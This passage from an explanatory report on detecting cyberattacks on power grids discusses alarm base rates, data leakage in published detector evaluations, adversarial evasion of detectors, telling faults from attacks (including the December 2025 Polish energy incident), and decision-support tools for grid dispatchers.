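Suppose, for illustration, that missing an attack costs $1 million and a phone call to check a reading costs $10 of the operator's time. The call is then worth making if the probability of an attack is above about 1 in 100,000. When the detector with the 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm, the probability is 1 in 7,600, so the operator should call. When it raises no alarm, the probability is about 1 in 2.7 million, too low to justify a call. Even this poor detector is therefore useful for deciding when to check.

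The rule treats each alarm separately, so it does not account for the total time the calls take. At five minutes each, 72 calls take six hours a day, which leaves the operator too little time to watch the grid. The seventieth call therefore costs far more than $10. People also stop responding to an alarm that is nearly always false. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut the calls to about seven minutes a day.

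Suppose the response is to cut the control network's outside connections and send crews to run the substations by hand. If doing this needlessly costs $200,000, the threshold is one in six, or about 17%. A single alarm from the better detector has a one in 150 chance of being real, which is far below that threshold. If disconnecting would prevent only half of the $1 million loss, C_miss is $500,000 and the threshold rises to 29%.

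The two responses work best in sequence, because a check also provides a second source of evidence. Suppose the person at the meter reports a different value in 90% of attacks and, through misreadings and bad timing, in 1% of false alarms. After the alarm alone, the probability of an attack is one in 150, which justifies only a phone call. If the values differ, the probability rises to 37%, which is enough to justify disconnecting at either threshold. If they agree, it drops to about one in 1,500.

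### Reading published scores

To use these formulas, a company needs r and f, and would naturally look for them in published tests. A common mistake is to assume that the same share of alarms will be real in a control room as in a test. The later of Abdulin and Narimani's two detectors caught 88.61% of attacks on the 118-bus system and raised false alarms in about three of 2,880 clean snapshots. Because half of the test snapshots were attacks, 99.9% of its alarms were real. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, but attacks as rare as in the example above, about one alarm in 170 would be real. Three false alarms are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Allowing for chance alone, the true share of real alarms could be anywhere from one in 36 to one in 500.

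An F1 score doesn't help either, because it gives neither r nor f. Even a figure labelled "false alarm rate" needs checking, because Erbacher found papers that use the term for the share of alarms that are false, for the share of attacks that the detector misses, and for the average of two different error rates.

The larger problem is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training. Hoque and colleagues measured its effect more carefully than most. Their main data set, which has six labels, pairs network traffic recordings with simultaneous electrical measurements. Each label has 204 to 352 half-second windows, each with 22 physical and 12 traffic inputs. They tested their random forest in four ways and scored it by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the six labels.

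| How the researchers divided the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffle all windows, train on four-fifths, test on the rest | 0.96 |
| The same, but keep unbroken blocks of time together | 0.93 |
| Train on everything up to a given moment, test on what follows, for eight moments | 0.88 |
| Train on the first 75% of each recording, test on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Shuffling puts windows half a second apart into both the training and test sets, so the detector has already seen near-copies of many test windows. Keeping blocks together removes most of this overlap. The score drops further, to 0.88, because of drift. Conditions change, and a detector trained on early data performs worse on later data. A detector in a control room always runs on data recorded after its training, so 0.88 is a fairer figure than 0.96. It is an average over eight tests that ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. Hoque and colleagues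 consider the 0.80 figure pessimistic because it lies near the bottom of that range, and imprecise because it comes from a single split.

A different algorithm wouldn't have avoided the drop, since all five kinds the researchers tried lost between 0.05 and 0.12 under time-ordered testing. The best four then differed by only 0.03. A neural network that reads five windows at once had gained the most from shuffling, and it fell from 0.99 to 0.87.

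Even with time-ordered testing, a detector can score well by recognising the separate session in which each type of attack was recorded. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) deals with this by putting each recording wholly into training or wholly into testing, but that needs more than one recording per attack. Hoque and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound. They also discount their perfect score for false data injection, because the attacks in that data set made the current vary by about 11 standard deviations more than normal, and a careful attacker would change it less.

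The gap was far larger in *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a study of water-quality monitoring, where the same random forest scored 0.976 on a random split and 0.341 on a time-ordered one. The sensors reported every second or two, so the random split put almost identical readings in both the training and test data. The time-ordered score comes from a single run, and the study covers water rather than power, but grid measurements taken seconds apart are also very similar.

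*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. In 73% of them, at least some of the training used information that would not be available in practice, and 90% used unrepresentative data. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 83 data sets for industrial control systems and related fields, and only 15.7% came from systems in real operation. None of the 18 reviews it drew on reported a test on a continuous stream of data, which is what a control room receives.

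On IEC 104 traffic, the header-based detector from Hoque and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. Its recall was 87% for replayed messages and 98% for blocked reports. Both are structural attacks, which disturb the pattern of traffic. The detector missed most instances of three attacks that leave the pattern alone. Its recall was 11% for changed values, and it caught 35% of windows in which the attacker intercepted messages in transit and 32% of those in which the attacker posed as a legitimate device.

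Attacks filled 9% of these recordings, so roughly two-thirds of the alarms were real. With one ten-minute attack in 1,000 days, about one alarm in 3,500 would be real if the attacker blocked reports, and one in 31,000 if the attacker changed values. The detector would raise about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. The researchers say a usable detector would need a much lower false-alarm rate.

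### Attackers who adapt to the detector

All of these scores come from tests in which the attacker ignores the detector. Hoque and colleagues also simulated attackers who tried to fool it by shifting its inputs by up to a tenth of their normal spread. A random search for harmful changes lowered the main detector's macro-F1 from 0.96 to 0.79. An attacker who could query the detector and adjust to its outputs lowered the score to 0.67 by changing the physical inputs, and to 0.34 by changing the traffic inputs as well.

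The researchers describe these figures as limits on possible damage, not as the results of attacks someone could carry out on a grid. Their simulated attackers edited the detector's inputs directly, whereas a real attacker could influence a traffic input such as average packet size only indirectly. The data set also includes no model of the network, so nothing ensured that the altered measurements were physically possible.

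They then tried a more realistic version on the IEEE 14-bus system, where every altered measurement had to obey the simplified power-flow equations. A search program generated candidate attacks, kept the one the detector rated least suspicious, varied it, and repeated this for eight rounds. The detector's macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33. In a variant where some lines had no meters, the detector caught only 26% of the false data injections.

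So the collapse doesn't depend on impossible measurements, although the test still favors the attacker. The search requires a grid model and the detector's score for every candidate, and an intruder may have neither. An attack built on the simplified equations will also generally fail against the full estimator that control rooms use.

Training the detector on attacks of this kind raised the 26% to 53%. For the main detector, the researchers also tried randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the inputs many times and takes a majority vote of the results. Smoothing kept macro-F1 at 0.80 against the attacker who had lowered it to 0.67. However, the detector then raised false alarms in 9.1% of clean windows, which would be 131 a day at one snapshot a minute. Protecting recall this way makes each alarm less believable on an ordinary day without an attack.

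Arp and colleagues recommend that researchers assume an attacker who knows the detector and looks for its weaknesses. More than half of the papers they reviewed did not fully do this. A detector's published recall therefore applies only to the attacks used in the test, and a capable intruder will try to push recall in operation below that figure.

### A claim of flawless detection

Some published work reports perfect detection. James (2025), in *Machine Learning Detects and Prevents Grid Cyberattacks*, an article in the trade publication EEPower, reported a detector for IEC 104 traffic with "zero false positives or negatives". The claim comes from *Resilient cybersecurity in smart grid ICS communication using BLAKE3-driven dynamic key rotation*, by Dokku, Raj and colleagues (2025), in the journal Scientific Reports. They trained six algorithms to separate normal traffic from attacks, and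 all six scored 1.00 for accuracy, precision, recall and F1. They also built an intrusion detector with one of the six, XGBoost, and report that it made no errors.

Their traffic comes from the same collection that Hoque and colleagues used, Matoušek, Ryšavý and Grofčík (2022), *ICS Dataset for Smart Grid Anomaly Detection*, which contains recordings of real and virtual devices. The two teams used different attacks from it. Those in the flawless result include scanning, flooding, lost connections and an unauthorised device, most of which change who sends messages or how many. Hoque and colleagues' detector also did well on attacks that disturb the pattern of traffic, so easier attacks may explain part of the difference between the two results.

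But there are good reasons to distrust the perfect score. Dokku and colleagues split their data by percentage, such as 70% for training and 30% for testing, and also used five-fold cross-validation. They don't describe any test that trained on earlier data and tested on later data. They also altered the normal data before training. Some columns that were almost uncorrelated before this step had correlations of up to 0.75 in magnitude afterwards. The paper doesn't describe a matching change to the attack data. If only the normal records changed, an algorithm could get a perfect score by recognising the alteration, without learning anything about attacks.

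The labels look doubtful too. Dokku and colleagues count about 352,500 attack records, nearly all aimed at two devices whose exchanges make up 99.7% of the traffic. This suggests that they labelled every record in an attack file as an attack, including the ordinary messages between those devices. Hoque and colleagues labelled only the documented attack periods. Labelling every record as an attack would also explain why attacks made up 86% of the test cases for the random forest (105,764 attacks and 17,679 normal records). Six quite different algorithms all got everything right, probably because the task was too easy. Dokku and colleagues did avoid the common error of testing on artificial attack examples, which they used only in training.

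Suppose the result is sound anyway, with no false alarms in 17,679 normal cases. By a statistical rule of thumb, if no errors occur in n independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n, which here is about one in 5,900. In the example of one snapshot a minute, even an excellent detector with that false-alarm rate and perfect recall would be right only about once in 25 alarms.

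A company can measure the false-alarm rate better than any published test by running the detector on its own data for a long time before showing the alarms to operators. To establish that an alarm has at least an even chance of being real, it would need about 455,000 clean snapshots without a false alarm. At one snapshot a minute, that takes more than ten months, and longer if errors come in clusters. Kampourakis and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on separate data before the final test, and reporting false alarms per unit of time, the delay before detection and the number of alarms for each attack. The company has to measure recall on staged attacks, which may not resemble real ones. The base rate will remain an estimate, and the security analysts are best placed to update it.

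## Telling an attack from a fault

An operator who believes an alarm still has to work out what caused it. A short circuit, a broken instrument, a colleague's mistake and an intruder can all produce the same readings, and grid measurements alone are often not enough to tell them apart. The more promising methods also use records from the computer network, but researchers have tried them on only a few simulated events. Much of the first response is the same whatever the cause, but some routine actions that are appropriate after a fault, such as reclosing a breaker or resetting a controller, can do harm during an attack.

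### One alarm, several causes

An anomaly is any departure from how the grid or its computers should behave. Alihodžić and colleagues list equipment failures, communication problems, measurement noise, operator actions and attacks among the possible causes. Power engineers usually use "fault" to mean a short circuit, such as when a tree touches a line. Here it also includes equipment that fails by itself, such as a dead sensor. An operating error is a mistake by someone who is allowed to use the equipment. An attack is a deliberate attempt to disrupt the grid or deceive the people running it. Sometimes an error and an attack differ only in intent, which instruments can't measure.

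Suppose an alarm shows that a breaker has opened and the flow on its line has dropped to zero. Whatever the cause, this is an anomaly, and the operator sees the same two changes on the screen. There may have been a fault, in which case a protection relay, the device that monitors a line for short circuits, detected it and opened the breaker. The relay may also have malfunctioned and opened the breaker for no reason, or someone may have opened the wrong breaker by mistake. In an attack, an intruder may have sent the command to open the breaker, or the breaker may still be closed and both readings false.

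Power companies rely heavily on operators to judge what caused a disturbance. In *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination* (2014), Beaver, Borges and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory pointed out that this judgement is less certain in an attack because the attacker is trying to disguise the cause. They proposed using machine learning to help operators make it.

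### Classifiers trained on labelled disturbances

Oak Ridge National Laboratory staged many disturbances on a test grid, labeled each recording with its cause, and trained a classifier to predict the label. Researchers still use the data, which the laboratory produced with Mississippi State University. The test grid had two generators, two lines and four breakers with one relay each. The 37 scenarios included short circuits, line maintenance, normal running and three kinds of attack. The attacker either injected false data that imitated a fault, sent commands to open breakers, or changed the relays' settings.

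Each sample has 128 values. Of these, 116 come from the relays and their phasor measurement units, instruments that record voltages and currents many times a second with precise timestamps. The other 12 come from logs of the control panel, the relays and a network intrusion detector.

Alihodžić and colleagues trained several classifiers to sort 78,377 of these samples into "attack" and "natural". The best of them on the 116 measurements was right in 93% of cases and recognised 97% of the attacks. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it got right in each class, was 89.97%. From that you can work out how it did on the natural samples:

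(97.46% + x) / 2 = 89.97%, so x = 82.5%

The model misclassified almost 18% of the natural samples as attacks. If a storm caused 100 faults and the same error rate applied, the operator would get about 18 false attack reports at one of the busiest times of the year. In the test data, 71% of the samples were attacks, so these errors had little effect on overall accuracy.

Leaving out the logs didn't lower the scores, so the researchers concluded that electrical measurements are enough to tell attacks from natural events. But data leakage probably inflated their scores. They split the data at random, and *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) notes that neighbouring rows in these files are near-copies.

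*Stop Early, Stay Simple* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which no file supplied both training and test data. With five labels, no model scored above 0.45 in macro-F1, even with all 128 values. Random guessing would score about 0.2. Alihodžić and colleagues had scored 0.91 with only two labels, so the gap comes partly from the harder task, and partly from the false data, which were designed to imitate real faults. Even the stricter test did not require the models to deal with a new kind of attack, because every file contains almost the same scenarios.

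The Mississippi State group warns on its page *ICS data sets* that attacks in some separate data from a model gas pipeline could be identified from the recording conditions. Some of the attacks took place at one gas pressure and normal operation at another.

### Which came first

Another approach is to check the order of events. In a short circuit, the voltage collapses first, and then the relay sends messages to open the breaker. If an attacker forges those messages, the network traffic changes first, and the voltage changes only after the breaker opens.

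*Towards Real-Time Distinction of Power System Faults and Cyber Attacks* (Semertzis, Goyel and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for telling faults from attacks by comparing voltages from phasor measurement units with the number of messages on the substation's network. In quiet periods, a relay repeats its message every 0.1 to 5 seconds. When it trips a breaker, it sends a burst of messages 0.5 to 4 milliseconds apart.

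The method turns each second of data into an image. First it scales the voltages to run from −1 to 1 and converts each scaled value xᵢ into an angle, φᵢ = arccos(xᵢ). The pixel for moments i and j is then

Vᵢⱼ = cos(φᵢ + φⱼ)

Each pixel depends on the voltage at two moments, and its position shows which two. The software makes a second image, N, from the message counts in the same way, and multiplies the two images pixel by pixel to get Vᵢⱼ × Nᵢⱼ. The combined image shows whether the voltage or the traffic changed first. A new combined image is ready every tenth of a second.

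The researchers tested this on a simulated nine-bus grid connected to real relays. In the first case, they put a short circuit in the middle of a line. The voltage at one end fell to 22% of normal, the relays at both ends sent bursts of messages, and the breakers isolated the line within 38 milliseconds. In the second case, forged messages opened the breaker at one end. Network traffic rose first, and then the voltage fell by only 1.3%. At the other end of the line, the voltage changed but the traffic stayed normal, so anyone monitoring only that substation would have missed the evidence of the attack.

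Two cases can show that the idea works but are too few to estimate an error rate. The researchers left automatic classification of the images for later work. An earlier method from the same university, described in *Towards Real-Time Distinction of Power System Faults and Cyber Attacks* (Abedi, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2023), didn't use images. It combined the same two kinds of data with a statistical forecasting model and told faults from attacks in less than 0.2 seconds, also on a nine-bus system.

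Semertzis and colleagues assume that every substation has a phasor measurement unit, that nobody has tampered with its data, and that the control centre can monitor the traffic inside each substation. They also kept the load on the grid constant, though it never is in practice. The clocks have to agree closely, because when a line trips within 38 milliseconds, an error of a few hundredths of a second could reverse the apparent order of events.

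A larger limitation is that the order of events, though it separates a fault from a command, doesn't show whether the command was legitimate. When an operator opens a breaker remotely, the message also comes before the voltage change. Semertzis and colleagues mention control-room commands and equipment malfunctions as other possible causes, but leave them out of the test. In Ukraine in 2015, the intruders used the operators' own control software, so the sequence would have looked much like ordinary switching. The operator can settle whether a command was legitimate faster by asking if anyone in the room sent it.

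### Three records of the same value

A measurement sent from an instrument to a control program can leave a record at the instrument, in the network message and in the program's log. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses disagreements between these records to find where something went wrong. The method is for software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small power sources.

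The analyst starts with an incident report that names an abnormal value. Software then traces the value through the program's code, backwards to where it came from and forwards to the commands it affects. In the researchers' example this produced a diagram with 57 steps, which the software cut to 41 by removing the less important ones. The analyst picks out the path that fits the recorded events. The software compares the records along it with normal past values and matches the result to a list of known patterns. Three of them matter most:

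| Instrument and message | Message and program log | Further evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | The value is abnormal | Fault |
| Differ | Agree | The value is abnormal | False data injected on the way |
| Agree | Agree | The program's later results don't follow from the value | Someone altered the program's memory |

In one case, the instrument recorded a magnitude of about 1.16 million, while the message and the log both had 1.43 million, so someone had changed the value between the instrument and the program. In another case, all three records showed 1.97 million, far outside the normal range, which suggested a fault.

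The researchers tested the method on five cases, using event records they had made up to resemble real ones, and it got four right. In the fifth, a real fault occurred and an attacker also slightly changed the value in the network message. The records no longer agreed, so they didn't match the pattern for a fault, and the analyst concluded that the cause was false data. The analyst was right about the tampering but missed the fault by looking for a single cause. An operator who accepted this answer would have called the security analysts and left the faulty equipment running.

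The method needs complete message captures, detailed program logs and a person who knows the system well. It also cannot start until someone has written an incident report, so it suits an investigation better than the first few minutes in a control room.

### Weighing rival causes

In the pattern method, a person makes the final judgement. Ahsan, Zhu and Liu (2026) tried to automate that step in *Bayesian Network-based Reasoning for Assisting the Differentiation between Cyberattacks and Undetected Faults*. They used a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked statements, each with a table showing how its probability depends on the statements linked to it. Their network has 13 pieces of evidence from the pattern matching, nine intermediate statements and three possible causes.

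The probabilities come from expert judgement. For example, the network puts the probability of a real deviation in the field at 90% if a pattern that points to abnormal field measurements is present, and at 20% if it is absent. If a missing log leaves the chance of the pattern at 50%, the result is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. The network combines many such steps into a probability for each cause. The researchers ran it on the first four cases from the earlier work.

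| True cause | Fault | False data | Altered memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 78% | 55% | 31% |
| False data | 25% | 68% | 25% |
| Altered memory | 19% | 29% | 75% |
| Altered memory, with signs of a fault | 50% | 24% | 69% |

The network gave the true cause the highest percentage every time. The rows don't add up to 100% because the network treats each cause as a separate yes/no question. This allows for two causes at once, but an operator could easily misread the percentages. In the first row, false data gets 55% although nobody had injected any. The network also doesn't represent the rarity of attacks separately, so rarity affects the percentages only if the experts allowed for it in their tables.

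The ranking was fragile too. When the researchers lowered a few of the experts' probabilities in the first case, including two from 90% to 70%, fault and false data tied at 51%. When they instead made one piece of evidence uncertain, false data moved ahead of fault, the true cause, by 55% to 52%. Similar changes in the second case narrowed false data's lead but didn't eliminate it. Logs often go missing in real incidents, so I doubt the exact percentages would help an operator much. It would be more useful to list which causes remain possible and which missing record would help decide between them.

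*AI-Enabled Fault Detection and Cyberattack Differentiation Using ICS Kill Chain* (John, Gowdanakatte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a separate category for events that are both physical and cyber. A neural network looks for patterns in electrical measurements and substation messages. A language model then relates these patterns to the usual stages of an attack on a control system and drafts a response for a person to review. The team, from Siemens Energy, tested the system on simulations of a 39-bus grid.

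### Poland, 29 December 2025

An attack in Poland shows how hard the diagnosis can be without any of these tools. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, someone attacked wind farms, solar farms and two heat-and-power plants. CERT Polska, one of the country's three national computer emergency teams, investigated. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, is the source for most of this account.

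At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the local distribution grids after the attacker damaged remote terminal units in the farms' normally unstaffed substations. The farms kept generating, but the distribution companies could no longer control them remotely. A control-room operator who lost contact with one farm during a snowstorm could easily mistake the attack for a communications fault. That explanation would be less plausible if many farms lost contact on the same day, but only someone who could see several of them would notice.

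The national grid remained stable. CERT Polska found that the attacker's access put generation at the farms at risk, but that losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the grid at the time.

At the larger of the two plants, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, the attacker tried to run a program that destroys data across the company's computers. Security software on those computers detected and blocked this automatically, so control-room staff did not have to diagnose anything. Signs of an intruder had appeared months earlier.

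The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people, and reconstructing what happened there took more than three months. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the plant came under attack at about 7:00. Controllers stopped, which shut down a steam turbine and the process-water treatment system. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the company assumed that their engineers had made a mistake and reported the event for information only.

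Staff began the recovery at about 7:30. The attacker was active in the plant's network from about 5:30 until about 10:10, so for more than two and a half hours the staff were repairing a system that the attacker could still reach. They reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. This shortened the outage but also erased the controllers' logs, and the manufacturer, Siemens, confirmed that nobody could recover them. No customer lost heat or electricity.

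The contractor theory was reasonable, but there was evidence against it. Plant staff said that someone had locked the stopped controllers with a password. The attacker had also reset ten network devices and given them new passwords and unreachable addresses. A maintenance engineer might stop a controller by accident, but would be very unlikely to do all of that. Checking the order of events would have helped less, because the command comes before the turbine stops whether a contractor or an intruder sends it.

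Information from outside the plant exposed the attack. CERT Polska knew about the other incidents that day and handled this one as a possible attack from the start. It now advises companies to report unexplained failures and disruptions as well as confirmed attacks.

### Whether the cause matters to the first response

You could argue from the smaller plant's experience that operators don't need to know the cause. The staff were wrong about it and still kept 50,000 people warm. Waiting for the right answer would have taken months. An overloaded line also heats up the same way whether lightning or an intruder disconnected the line next to it, and the operator may have only 15 minutes to reduce its load.

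I think this argument is right about the first steps but wrong about some of the later ones. Anwar, Mahmood and Shah (2015), in *A data-driven approach to distinguish cyber-attacks from physical faults*, warn that mistaking a fault for an attack, or the reverse, can lead to a response that itself causes a serious failure. An operator who mistakes storm damage for an attack might cut the control network's connections and lose sight of the grid when monitoring is most needed. One who mistakes an attack for a fault may repair the damage but leave the intruder connected.

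Some actions are sensible under any explanation:

- Get a reading that doesn't come through SCADA, by phoning someone at the site or a neighbouring company.
- Keep people away from equipment whose state is uncertain.
- Ask who is working on the affected equipment, and have them pause and say exactly what they did.
- Relieve an overload once a second source confirms it. If there is no time to check, choose a measure that is easy to reverse before cutting off customers.
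- Save the alarm list, with times, and photograph the screens.
- Send a crew to any unstaffed site that has gone silent, because the drive may take longer than the diagnosis.
- Tell the security analysts, even if the cause looks innocent.

The software could also block the destructive program at the larger Polish plant without waiting for a diagnosis, because nobody wants a program to wipe the company's computers, whoever started it.

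Other actions depend on the cause:

| Action | After a fault | After an operating error | During an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-energise a line by closing its breaker | Right once the short circuit has cleared | Right once everyone is clear of the line | Risky until the attacker's access is cut and someone has checked the relay settings |
| Trust remote readings | Usually right, apart from damaged instruments | Usually right | Wrong until an independent source confirms them |
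| Reset a controller and reload its program | Often right | Often right | Erases evidence, and the attacker may stop it again |
| Cut remote connections | Usually wrong, because operators lose their view and control | Usually wrong | Often right, if crews can take over on site |

Re-energising a line is the most dangerous of these to get wrong. Closing the breaker feeds any short circuit that is still there, and it could kill a crew if the breaker was opened so that they could work on the line. In an attack, the line itself may be sound but still unsafe to re-energise, because the attacker may have disabled its relay. Alihodžić and colleagues describe attacks on relays that stop a breaker from opening during a real fault. A line with a disabled relay can carry power normally, but nothing will disconnect it at the next short circuit.

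Resetting a controller can destroy evidence, so staff would ideally copy the logs first, but in freezing weather they can't leave the heating off for long. At the smaller Polish plant, the passwords may also have left them no quick way into the controllers except a reset. If several controllers have stopped and the process can run without one of them, staff could disconnect that one from the network and leave it powered on for the investigators. They should also cut outside connections before reloading the others, or the intruder may stop them again.

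## Turning a warning into advice for the operator

An operator who knows that an attack is likely still has to decide what to do with lines, breakers and power stations. Dispatchers at one American utility needed warnings written as statements they could act on, and they needed other people to watch for attacks too. Researchers have designed software that interprets alarms, ranks the equipment at risk or recommends actions. But most software that recommends actions on the grid itself comes from research on ordinary operation, and it treats the measurements as correct. If an attacker has falsified them, the software may recommend an unnecessary change or fail to recommend a necessary one.

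### What dispatchers need

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, set out in 2014 to design displays that would help operators and security staff recognise a cyber attack. *Employing a User-Centered Design Process for Cybersecurity Awareness in the Power Grid* (Scholtz, Franklin and colleagues, 2018) describes the first steps, which the researchers took with one transmission utility. They interviewed 12 of its 15 dispatchers in the control room during their shifts. When a dispatcher was busy, they watched instead and noted which colleagues he or she had to contact.

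The researchers concluded that dispatchers can't be solely responsible for watching for cyber attacks and that they rely on well-defined procedures for communicating with others. Dispatchers also need what the researchers call "operable statements" before they can work out a response. An earlier PNNL paper, *Cybersecurity Awareness in the Power Grid* (2016), gives part of the reason dispatchers can't keep watch alone. They have to react to an incident so quickly that they have no time to look for signs of an attack in their first response.

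A warning can be written in plain language and still leave the operator unsure what to do. *Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids* (2025) proposes plain-language security alerts and gives a sample that reports unusual logins from an outside address to critical SCADA servers at a substation. A dispatcher can't tell from this alert whether the substation's readings are still reliable or whether to do anything. A more useful version might be: "Don't rely on readings from this substation. Phone the crew there before you switch anything. Security analysts are tracing the login."

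The PNNL researchers also watched the utility take part in GridEx III, a two-day exercise that simulated physical and cyber attacks on the grid. On the second day, malicious code turned up in data from the field. The security tools hadn't identified it, so the analyst didn't know about it. Some players didn't know what equipment the substations contained. The dispatchers would normally have sent a crew, but concern for the crew's safety delayed this. Scholtz and colleagues point out that a crew could have fixed the problem without learning how the code had got there.

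They then surveyed 33 people, 22 of them dispatchers. The dispatchers said that a display warning of cyber attacks would be useful and that they might be the right people to judge whether an attack was under way, but they disagreed among themselves about whether they were the right people to stop one. When the researchers described four possible displays, 25 people chose the one showing the condition of the SCADA system, and only 11 chose the one showing the condition of the control room.

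PNNL's proposed tool collects alerts from different systems, looks for combinations that suggest an attack, and notifies whoever has the authority to act. For example, an unexpected restart of a remote terminal unit could be a glitch, but the tool treats it as suspicious if it has also received a sign that someone may have broken into the substation. The dispatcher gets a short title and explanation, a list of equipment that may be affected, the alarms in order, and the relevant procedures. The display also shows who already knows and how to reach the person responsible for the response.

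When the researchers showed drawings of this display to the utility, staff doubted that anyone could keep the names, phone numbers and procedures up to date. The dispatchers also asked for more detail than their interviews had suggested, including the low-level data behind each alert, so advice to operators apparently has to include the evidence for it. The researchers had planned a simple view for dispatchers and a detailed one for specialists, but switched to a shared display that gives everyone all the information.

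At that point the tool existed only as drawings. The researchers planned to build it and measure how long staff took to recognise a simulated attack. The U.S. Department of Energy's fact sheet on the project, *Enabling Situation Assessment/Awareness for Utility Operators and Cybersecurity Professionals*, lists a cost of $1.98 million, an end date of September 2019 and a planned demonstration in a utility's operations centre.

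### Four degrees of support

Software can take over more or less of the work between a warning and a decision. Suppose a detector flags the readings from one substation:

| Degree of support | What the operator might get |
|---|---|
| Showing data | The alarm, next to the readings it concerns |
| Interpreting | "These four alarms belong to one event, and the flow on line 2 may be false" |
| Recommending | "Phone the substation. If the flow is real, move 25 MW of generation" |
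| Acting | A notice that the software has disconnected the substation's network link |

Systems further down the table leave the operator with less to do and fewer chances to notice that the software started from a wrong reading.

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) sets out a design from RTE, the French transmission company. It reports that operators mostly look for solutions by hand and test them in a simulator, with little software to suggest any. The proposed assistant would sort information by task, recommend actions and warn of consequences. It might handle some tasks by itself, but the operator would stay responsible for the grid. The paper places the assistant closest to "semi-automatic" on a five-grade scale used in public transport, from manual to unattended operation.

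Software that acts by itself is already common on the grid. Protection relays open breakers in a fraction of a second, and security software blocked the attack on the larger Polish plant. A person would have been too slow in both cases. The decision about which customers to disconnect is much harder to hand over to software.

### A map of suspicious traffic

CyResGrid, a system from Delft University of Technology, interprets network traffic. Presekal, Ştefanov and colleagues designed it to catch intruders while they are still exploring the network, before they open a breaker. Their paper *Anomaly Detection and Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Power Systems* (2025) notes that the known attacks on power grids did not involve false measurements, although most detection research concentrates on them.

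CyResGrid records how much traffic each device handles every second and which devices communicate with each other. It stores the connections in a matrix, A, with a 1 for each pair of devices that communicate and a 0 for every other pair. A neural network then combines each device's traffic with that of its neighbours:

G = (W ⊙ Âᵏ)X

X holds the recent traffic of every device, and W holds weights that the network learns. Â is A plus the identity matrix, so each device's own traffic also counts. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The exponent k sets how many steps away a neighbour can be. With k = 2, a relay's traffic can affect the forecast for the control centre if both communicate with the same gateway.

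A second part of the model learns how the traffic changes over time and forecasts it. The forecast is smoother than the raw traffic, which makes it easier for a classifier to label each device as normal or anomalous. The operator sees a diagram of the network with normal devices in blue and anomalous ones in red. An orange triangle marks any device that isn't on the company's list. The researchers call this diagram an attack graph, although the term more often means a diagram of the routes an intruder could take.

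CyResGrid was tested on a simulated grid with 27 substations. In one test, a flood of messages came from inside substation 26. On the diagram, devices there turned red while the substation's gateway and the control centre stayed blue, which showed that the source was local. In another test, an unlisted device scanned substation 7 and appeared as a triangle. CyResGrid treats any unlisted device as part of an attack, so a contractor's new laptop would probably appear as a triangle too.

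Across all the attacks, CyResGrid wrongly marked only about 0.14% of normal cases as anomalous, but it caught only 47% of the anomalous ones, so an operator shouldn't take a blue diagram to mean that no attacker is in the network. Floods were easy to catch because they add so much traffic. On slow scans meant to escape notice, it caught about 11% and wrongly marked 8% of normal cases, so only about one red mark in 70 was correct.

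### Which lines an intruder could reach

A red device on a network diagram means little to a dispatcher who doesn't know what the device controls. Sahu, Davis and colleagues built Cyber-Physical Resilient Energy Systems (CYPRES), a prototype led by Texas A&M University, around a table that lists each protection relay with its network address, the line it protects and the breakers it controls (*Design of Next-Generation Cyber-Physical Energy Management Systems*). With this table, an alarm about a network address can be traced to the line that the relay at that address protects.

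CYPRES also estimates how far an intruder may have got. It uses a Bayesian network in which each node represents whether a device is compromised, and it updates the probabilities when new alarms arrive. In the researchers' example, a computer behind a compromised firewall has a 51% probability of being compromised too. Suppose that an intruder who controls that computer has a 40% chance of taking over a relay, and that there is no other way to reach the relay. If the firewall is compromised, the probability that the relay is too is then 0.51 × 0.40, or about 20%.

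A companion program, CyPSA-Live, ranks equipment by measures such as the number of steps from the intruder's point of entry and betweenness centrality, which is how often a device lies on the shortest paths between other devices. Some measures combine the computer network with the power grid, so a relay can rank high because it is both easy to reach and important to the grid. In the program, users can patch a weakness and see how the routes and the ranking change. Other options are to operate relays by hand or to isolate the compromised part of the network. CYPRES can also use logic in substation controllers to detect an attack and respond on the spot.

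The researchers demonstrated this on an invented grid with 2,000 buses and 1,250 substations. They call it a proof of concept and report no test of whether it improves decisions. CyPSA-Live builds its routes from a public database of known software weaknesses, so it can't rank the risk from unpublished ones. Davis (2021) adds in *An Energy Management System Approach for Power System Cyber-Physical Resilience* that companies have not historically documented the connections such a system needs. The utility in the PNNL project doubted that it could keep a list of phone numbers current, and a table of every relay, address and breaker would take far more work to maintain.

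Much of the output is also for someone other than the dispatcher, who can't patch a server during an emergency. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) presents another system that uses a Bayesian network to help choose countermeasures, explicitly for security operations centres. The dispatcher can use the part that describes the consequence for the grid, for instance that a particular line might open without a command, and prepare for it as for any other N-1 case.

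### Charging generators for detection errors

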